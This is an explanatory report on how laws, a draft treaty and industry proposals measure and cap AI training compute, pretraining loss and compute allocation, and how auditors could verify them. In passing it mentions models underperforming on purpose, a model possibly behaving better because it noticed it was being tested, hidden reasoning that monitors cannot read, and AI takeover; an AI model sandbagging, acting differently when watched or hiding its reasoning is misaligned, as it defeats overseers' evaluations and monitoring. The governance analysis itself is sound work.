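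How capable the generating model must be depends on the kind of data. For rephrasing, the source page supplies the facts, which is presumably why a model with a billion weights is good enough. For worked solutions and reasoning traces, the teacher must be able to solve the problem. *SERA* concludes that at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, synthetic data may not be enough for further progress and developers might need reinforcement learning. If that is right, distillation helps a trailing developer catch up more than it helps the leader pull ahead, and a state that was behind when a treaty began would gain the most from unrestricted data generation.

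A leading developer has one way to train a better model on its own model's outputs. If the model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts and a reliable test can identify the correct attempt, training on these successes can teach it to solve such problems more often. This takes a lot of inference, since the model must generate about a hundred attempts for each one kept.

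## How laws and a draft treaty define training

If a developer generates a hundred attempts at a problem and trains on one, a limit on training could count the computing for all hundred attempts, for the one it kept, or only for the weight updates. Three laws and a draft treaty give different answers. The laws, in the European Union, California and New York, impose extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers whose models pass a certain number of FLOP, but they do not cap training. The draft treaty, which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025, would ban training above a certain number of FLOP.

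### The EU's broad count

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation of the Act's articles, counts computing used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed the threshold as of 2025.

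Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published that July, developers should generally count all computing that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, they should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computing used to generate all 100.

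Developers may leave out several other kinds of computing:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may look the same as other public data
- training a teacher model for distillation, or a reward model
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- experiments that only taught the staff something, including failed attempts at synthetic data

The exemption for public data is a large gap. A developer who trains on Hugging Face's FinePhrase counts none of the computing used to produce it. A developer could also publish its own synthetic data to avoid counting the computing used to generate it, although its rivals could then use the data too.

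The guidelines allow a 30% error in the estimate. They predate the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data. The count presumably includes reinforcement learning rollouts, because the model learns from them, but a developer could argue that only the updates count.

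New York's RAISE Act originally went further, covering models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as any model distilled from one of them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now nearly identical to California's. A student model trained cheaply on a frontier model's outputs therefore falls outside the law unless its own training passes 10^26 operations.

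### The draft treaty's three thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. Its examples include pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself. The draft sets three thresholds.

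| Size of run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

The separate cap on post-training mainly applies to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them with public weights. No treaty could stop people from using those models, but it could forbid large modifications. The draft therefore counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

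The draft permits inference on existing models, and its inspectors would start by checking whether chips are doing inference or training. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. As of August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for the difference to matter much. That judgment looks weaker now that employees of the leading AI companies have asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on training alone would not be enough if a model could substantially automate AI research.

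The draft covers synthetic data only as a method. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data generation, and runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. The developer must also give inspectors access to all the training code and data. Inspectors could therefore refuse a large run that relies on synthetic data, but the computing used to generate the data would not count toward the cap.

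The draft treaty's thresholds apply to each run, and its articles on definitions and training do not say whether several runs on one model add up. Cursor, for example, updates its Composer model about five times a day. Suppose each update trains on 10 billion tokens and the model uses 37 billion weights per token, so that an update takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer never has to report an update if each is a separate run, but if they are all one run, it needs approval within a day and exceeds the post-training cap after nine days. The draft restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but frequent updates have an ordinary commercial purpose. The EU and the two states avoid the problem by counting all the training that went into a model.

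### Six workloads under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to the workloads from earlier sections. Some entries rely on the most natural reading of the wording, and a regulator could decide otherwise.

| Computing for | EU | California and New York | Draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | Counts | Probably counts, as part of reinforcement learning | Unclear |
| Reward scoring | Probably counts, but training the reward model does not | Probably counts | Unclear |
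| Discarded rollouts | Counts | Probably counts | Unclear |
| Synthetic data from the developer's own model | Counts unless the data is public | Probably does not count | Does not count, but needs an approved method in runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| Synthetic data from another developer's model | Counts unless the data is public, but training the teacher does not | Probably does not count | Same as above |
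| Live customer traffic later used for training | Unclear | Probably does not count, but the updates do | Does not count, but the updates do |

The draft treaty is unclear on rollouts because it lists reinforcement learning as a training run without saying which of its operations to add up. A strict inspector could count the whole job. An operator could answer that generating text does not optimize any weights and that only the updates count. For R1-Zero, the choice might decide whether the run needs approval. If its attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the updates took about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the monitoring threshold, while updates and rollouts together took about 1.3 × 10^22. (The average length is a guess, and longer attempts would put both figures above the threshold.)

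The EU texts can be read either way on whether the computing used for live traffic counts as training. That computing contributed to a later model's capabilities, and the replies are model-written text that nobody published. But its purpose was to answer customers, and it happened after the model that wrote the replies was deployed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, proposes a test that would settle some of these cases. The test counts computing that directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating rollouts therefore counts, but generating ordinary synthetic data does not, because other developers could train on the same data. The study acknowledges that this conflicts with the recital, which names synthetic data generation.

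Cursor uses replies from its current model to make the next update. Oddly, answering a paying customer would count as training under this test if Cursor later used the reply, but not if the customer had Privacy Mode on.

### Counting a trillion tokens

Erben and colleagues estimate inference at 2 FLOP per token for each weight the model uses, and training at 6. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so writing a trillion tokens with it takes

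$$2 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 7.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is seven times the draft treaty's monitoring threshold and about 7% of the level at which it bans training. Generating the data needs no approval under the present wording, but would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors if the draft counted it as training. Training a model of the same size on the trillion tokens would take three times as much computation, or 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft would allow this in pretraining, with approval, but prohibit it in post-training.

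The formula leaves out the prompts, which also take 2 FLOP per weight per token to read. This matters for rewriting, where the prompts include the source text. FinePhrase's model read about 1.4 trillion tokens of source text to write 486 billion. Because the model has only 1.7 billion weights, reading and writing together took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold.

An inspector who knew only the chip time would instead put the FinePhrase job well above the threshold. The job used 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations per second, so the chips could have done about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft counts the operations done, so the lower figure is the right one, but an inspector could find it only in the operator's records.

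The compute used to generate synthetic data hardly matters yet under the laws of the EU and the two US states. With a model like R1, a developer would have to generate about 135 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP from data generation alone, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. The Commission's 30% margin for error on a 10^25 estimate is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to generate 40 trillion tokens. Arcee generated 8 trillion and K2-Horizon 10 trillion, so either project could leave out its data generation and probably stay within the permitted error. The wording of the definition matters much more at the draft treaty's thresholds, which are 10 to 10,000 times lower.

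### Do compute thresholds still work?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training computation predicts a model's abilities less and less well. Inference contributes to this because users can get better answers from a fixed model by letting it reason for longer or try several times, and developers can use inference to generate data to train the model on.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They also show that post-training can use very little compute. One stage of training on human preferences for Tülu 405B, an open model, took about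 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

The study still recommends keeping the thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before starting a run, and outsiders can check it against hardware use without seeing the model. The alternatives look worse. A limit on cost would need frequent updates, because the price of computation falls about 1.35-fold a year, and nobody has agreed which costs to include. A limit on benchmark scores applies only after the model exists, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities than FLOP, but say that no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

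Erben and colleagues would exclude the extra computing from inference scaling when users run a finished model, because the threshold applies to developers. They would include it when a developer uses the same techniques during training. This is sensible for the EU because its threshold helps the Commission choose which models to examine, and the Commission can still designate a small model if its capabilities prove dangerous. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggest raising it to 10^26 FLOP. But Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that.

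A treaty cap has a harder job, because it is meant to stop capabilities from rising at all. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would match what a run at the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP achieves now. This is why the draft also restricts research on better training methods. If synthetic data halves the training computation a model needs, the gain equals about eight months of this progress. An operator could get that gain using chips that the draft counts as doing inference.

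Inference scaling is a stronger objection to a FLOP cap in a treaty than to a reporting threshold in a law. A cap could still be useful because it restrains pretraining, and most developers still need a strong pretrained model before reinforcement learning or rewritten data helps much. For example, R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been stopped by a ban at 10^24. The cap becomes less useful as more of the improvement comes from computing it doesn't count. Some proposals try to avoid this problem by limiting the result of pretraining or the purpose of the computing instead.

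### What arms control suggests about definitions

Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on arms control treaties. One lesson they take from those treaties is to use numbers where possible, because parties can dispute what words mean. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each.

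A numerical limit can settle a dispute only if both sides measure the same thing in the same way. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, another precedent, limited warships by displacement but excluded fuel and reserve boiler water, so a ship could be heavier at sea than its treaty figure. The EU's exemptions for public data and teacher models similarly allow a model's official FLOP count to be much lower than the computing used to develop it. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did not enter into force until 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on better ways to measure an explosion's yield. For a FLOP cap, the equivalent would be an agreed method for telling the operations of a rollout from those of a customer's request.

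Definitions based on purpose are easier to write but weaker. The protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues, who wanted a stronger rule, point out that this wording doesn't prohibit building such a system by accident. The recital in the EU AI Act has a similar weakness because it covers methods "intended" to improve a model. A developer who stores a model's replies to customers for billing, then decides a month later to train on them, did not intend to improve a model when the chips generated those replies.

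The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the closest parallel to the problem of inference. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because underground tests were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. A treaty that bans only what inspectors can detect is enforceable, but it gives both sides a reason to move their work to whatever it leaves out. Erben and colleagues expect a similar problem with compute rules, because each definition creates an incentive to design training methods that technically comply but avoid being counted.

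### What a verifier could check

A complete definition of training can be impossible to check. The narrowest definition, which counts only the weight updates, is the easiest to check from outside because the updates cause gradient traffic between server groups. The draft treaty would let inspectors limit bandwidth to separate inference from training. But this definition leaves out most of the computing in a run like INTELLECT-2.

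The EU's definition covers much more, but it depends on facts that don't appear in network traffic, such as whether a dataset will become public or what the operator intended. If discarded rollouts count, that part of the definition is easier to check than a narrower version would be, because an inspector can add up everything the rollout machines produce without knowing which attempts the trainer used. The inspector would still have to identify the rollout machines, which is difficult.

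Counting all the computation in a data center would avoid the need to classify it as training or inference, but a cap on that total would be unworkable. The draft treaty estimates that 16 H100 chips running at half their top speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed, 10,000 chips would reach it in 28 hours, so any commercial service that large would exceed the limit on its second day.

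Regulators could also ask each developer for two estimates of the computing it used, one based on chip hours and one on the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues, who suggest this, would treat a gap of more than tenfold as a sign of false reporting. Cloud companies could report how much computing a customer rented. These methods suit regulators who can demand documents, and they work best for developers who are basically honest. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect false figures that are consistent with each other, and that direct checks would need access to the hardware. California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after that, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

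Inspectors may be best able to check synthetic data at the training run that uses it. The draft treaty already gives them access to the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. They could count the synthetic tokens, multiply by the size of the model that wrote them, and add the result to the run's total without having monitored the machines that generated them. They would still have to rely on the operator to say which text is synthetic, which model wrote it and how much was thrown away, and the operator could understate all of these. They also could not inspect a secret training run.

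Some data generation would also happen outside the monitored sites. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, on the reasoning that they are too slow for a banned training run. Sixteen H100s could have generated all of FinePhrase in about 38 days. Lowering the limit would slow such generation, but Scher and colleagues expect that even clusters of 16 will be hard to find.

Under the draft treaty, an operator must switch off its chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance that they are not doing something prohibited. This is workable while data generation is legal, because inspectors only have to rule out large-scale training. If a broader definition brought data generation under the cap, inspectors would have to rule out data generation too at every site that serves customers, and most of those sites could not prove where all their output went.

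## Limits on pretraining loss and on compute for capability research

Two proposals from November 2026 would not require inspectors to sort computation into training and inference. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limiting how well a model may predict text at the end of pretraining, whatever computation went into it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggested limiting the share of a company's chips used to make models more capable, including chips that run inference for that purpose. Both proposals address AI companies, which could adopt the limits voluntarily or under national law. A treaty between rivals would also need checks that work against a hostile government.

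### What loss measures

Loss is the error that pretraining reduces. To compare models, developers average it over a test text that the models have not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position $i$. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is $e^L$, or 2 in this example, because the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Loss and log-perplexity are therefore the same quantity. It also measures compression, since a program that uses the model to store text needs fewer bits for tokens the model expected.

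Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. To support the case for a shared metric, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's codebase. The best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

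*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki asks developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

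The first such limit could apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

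For a regulator, the main advantage of limiting loss is that loss measures the result of training. The compute used to generate Arcee's 8 trillion synthetic tokens counts as training compute under some legal definitions and not under others. A loss limit avoids this ambiguity, because synthetic data that improves a model's predictions brings the model closer to the limit however the data was produced.

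### Similar loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it to set a limit. The most important for a verifier is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

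机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
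| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the figures within one company are comparable.)

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. That increase is more than twice the gap between Claude Fable 5 (169.9), released in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 (179.4), Anthropic's strongest public model. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

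*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to dispute that. The figures can't isolate its contribution, because OpenAI also changed other parts of post-training between these models. But pretraining can't explain the gain, because the loss stayed the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, extends the point to a longer period. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best capability scores to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

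Loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not sped up nearly as much in 2026 as its improvements in loss. In a small example from Anthropic's data, an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4). A regulator who knew only a model's loss could therefore overestimate or underestimate its capability.

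Kaplan still considers loss a better guide than total training FLOP, because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. Since June the company has recommended a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

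### Incentives under a loss limit

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't buy pretraining loss and employees don't use it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do it, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. By contrast, a developer who wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

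A limit on pretraining loss gives a developer near the threshold a reason to make its score look worse, whereas developers normally have a reason to make benchmark scores look better. Evaluators keep benchmark tests secret so that developers can't train on them, but secrecy gives much less protection against a developer who wants a worse score.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a capable model can have a high loss. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice this, but subtler versions are harder to catch, and some may not count as cheating. A company could have ordinary technical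 reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden words, and the resulting loss would be hard to compare with that of other companies' models.

Even when companies measure loss honestly, their results need adjusting before they can be compared. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 200, the loss is 0.80 per token when the passage is divided into 250 tokens and about 0.63 when it is divided into 320, though the model has predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy. Davidmanheim would prefer to stop all training until there are agreed rules, but thinks loss is harder to game than most other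 metrics.

The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit on pretraining loss would shift development toward reinforcement learning. A developer that can't pretrain a better model can apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller one. It could even include pretraining's next-token prediction in the reinforcement learning stage. A loss limit therefore depends on a line between pretraining and post-training, which an operator can blur much as it can blur the line between training and inference.

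Kaplan argues that more reinforcement learning would also be less safe, since Anthropic runs thousands of training tasks and intense optimization magnifies any flaw in the tasks' rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model got larger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Four models are few, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being in a test, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitors to improve along with the models.

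Anthropic's alternative would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees and could test models before release.

Larsen and colleagues think Pachocki's proposal is good but weaker than some other ways of slowing AI. Their main objection is that it creates an overhang, a stock of unused progress. If companies are allowed to look for better pretraining methods but not to use them, someone can steal the methods, or a company that leaves the agreement can catch up very quickly. They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build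 smarter systems despite the limit. They see that as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one.

A network tap can't measure loss, so a verifier would need to run the pretrained model on test text, using hardware that both sides trusted. The model would have to come straight from pretraining, since later training changes its predictions, but an operator could hand over an earlier, weaker version instead. The limit would not help against a state that hid a whole pretraining run unless some other method found the run first.

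### Limiting compute by its purpose

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the research that leads to better models. They classify any computing that improves capabilities as "capabilities" compute, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training, and any internal inference that supports these activities.

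Their method starts with a company's own records:

- The company logs every job, with the chip type, the chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For inference, it also logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
- AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose, and the company converts different chips into a common unit.
- It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
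- An outside auditor checks the result.

They illustrate the result with invented figures for one company, before and after it slows down.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
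| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities compute falls from 66% to 20%. Both figures include paid customer inference that the company later trains on. Replies count even if the company paraphrases them before training, so it can't lower the totals by rewording them.

In a blog post of the same name, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate very roughly that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

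*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a definition. Cutting the compute spent on capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially, this should hold even if companies relabel their work to avoid the limit, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that meets these conditions would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they think companies should be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety research, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

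A narrower definition needs a rule for doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Westover and Sheffield would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if auditors found their categories too hard to apply.

### The four workloads under both limits

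| Workload | Limit on loss | Limit by purpose (Dean and Larsen) | Hard case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning in one data center (DeepSeek-R1) | No effect once pretraining is over | Updates and rollouts both count, the rollouts as internal inference | Rollouts that teach a model safe behavior |
| Reinforcement learning over the internet (INTELLECT-2) | No effect | Same, if the company reports the outside chips | Chips the company doesn't own |
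| Learning from customers (Cursor) | No effect | Updates count, and so does the customer inference used for them | A decision to train made weeks later |
| Synthetic data | Counts only if it lowers the loss of a model pretrained on it | Counts as data generation | Data bought from another company |

The loss limit restrains only one of the four, and only partly. It would not apply to synthetic data used in post-training, such as worked solutions or reasoning traces. The purpose limit covers all four in principle, and it avoids the draft treaty's uncertainty about rollouts.

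The hard cases involve record-keeping. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company that served a customer in one fortnight and decided in the next to train on the reply would have to amend an entry in a disclosure it had already published. An auditor could require this, but would have to trace each training dataset back to the requests it came from. If a customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company keeps no copy of the conversation, the log has no transcript. A company that keeps no copy has nothing to train on, but the auditor has to confirm that none exists.

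Data bought from another company is harder to detect, because the seller's logs and network traffic show only ordinary service to customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes more generally that an auditor must check whether a company is using other companies' models for its own research. Dean and Larsen list external compute and the misclassification of capabilities work among the loopholes that worry them most, because a company can drift into them without explicitly lying.

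They concede that capabilities compute is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as no exempt internal category allows work that greatly improves capabilities. That seems right for a clearly labeled category such as misuse classifiers, but it is less reassuring for safety research, where training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety and also make a better product.

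### What an auditor needs beyond traffic

Network traffic reveals little about a job's purpose, so the auditor has to look at the company's records. Dean and Larsen's logs would include code and datasets for research jobs, the account behind each request, inference transcripts, and links from each AI agent to the jobs it started. The links matter because agents now launch much of the work. An auditor who found a large training job would want to know which agent or employee had requested it, and why.

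Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that the logged compute did what the company says it did and checking that no compute is missing from the logs. Network taps could help with both, for instance by showing that a cluster logged as customer service sends its output to customers. But records of chip purchases and power use are probably better evidence of unlogged chips, since a tap can only monitor a cluster that somebody has already found.

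Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities, 40% more than allowed. They also accept that executives may deceive the auditors, or that employees may hide work from the executives, so they want companies to publish the disclosures in a form that carries legal liability, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires.

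Liability works within one legal system. A US court can punish an American company for a false disclosure, but a Chinese inspector has no court to turn to if the US government is behind the deception, and the reverse is also true. Under a treaty between states, the auditor would therefore have to read the code, datasets and prompts directly, which is close to the full access that supporters of human inspectors recommend. Both governments would find this much harder to accept than a tap that records only hashes.

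### How much compute the companies have

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well humans oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers, which the company expects to change if developers agree to slow down. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor these measures. Wheatley (2026) covered the release on 17 September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

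Estimates for other developers are mostly of total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, up from about 384,000 a year earlier. Its estimate for Anthropic, which rests partly on a leaked OpenAI memo, is over a million at the end of 2025, up from about 209,000. Epoch AI also says that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, which is consistent with Dean and Larsen's invented starting point of 66%.

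A cap set as a percentage allows more chips as a developer's total grows. A developer that used 66% of 384,000 chips for capabilities research would have used about 253,000, while a 15% cap on 1.74 million would allow 261,000. So a company that grew as fast as OpenAI did in 2025 could cut its share from 66% to 15% and still have as many chips for capabilities research as the year before. The cap would prevent that number from growing but would not reduce it. At half their top speed, those 261,000 chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about nine days.

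The percentage also depends on whose chips count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI says that including or excluding these chips may change its estimates by 10 to 25%. If a company uses 15 of its 100 chips for capability research, counting another 25 chips that a cloud partner runs for customers would lower the share from 15% to 12% without any change in the research.

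The workloads from earlier sections are tiny for a fleet of this size. At full capacity, OpenAI's chips could supply the chip-hours used for Hugging Face's FinePhrase dataset in about 30 seconds and those used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero run in about three and a half minutes. Generating a trillion tokens with the larger model used in the REWIRE project would take half an hour. The purpose limit would count all of these workloads but would hardly prevent any of them. A small job in reinforcement learning or synthetic data can produce a noticeable gain, so for these methods the weakest part of Westover and Sheffield's approach is their rule that small uses of compute are negligible. The three workloads are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and frontier runs are certainly larger.

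The cap would have more effect on the search for methods that work. Hugging Face's synthetic data project used more than seven times as many chip-hours as generating the final dataset alone, because the team first had to find out what gave the best data. Published results let other developers skip much of that search.

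## An experiment with bandwidth limits between servers

An auditor who limits compute by its purpose has to read a company's job logs, code and prompts. An interconnect limit requires none of that, because it only caps the data rate between groups of chips, at a level that lets prompts and replies through but not gradients. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of such a limit and ran training and inference under it.

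### Setting the limit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The example uses groups of 128 Nvidia H100 chips, the number Meta used for one copy of the model during most of pretraining. Each group needs to receive about 85 KB of prompts per second, whereas in Meta's training run it had to send and receive 131 GB of gradients per second.

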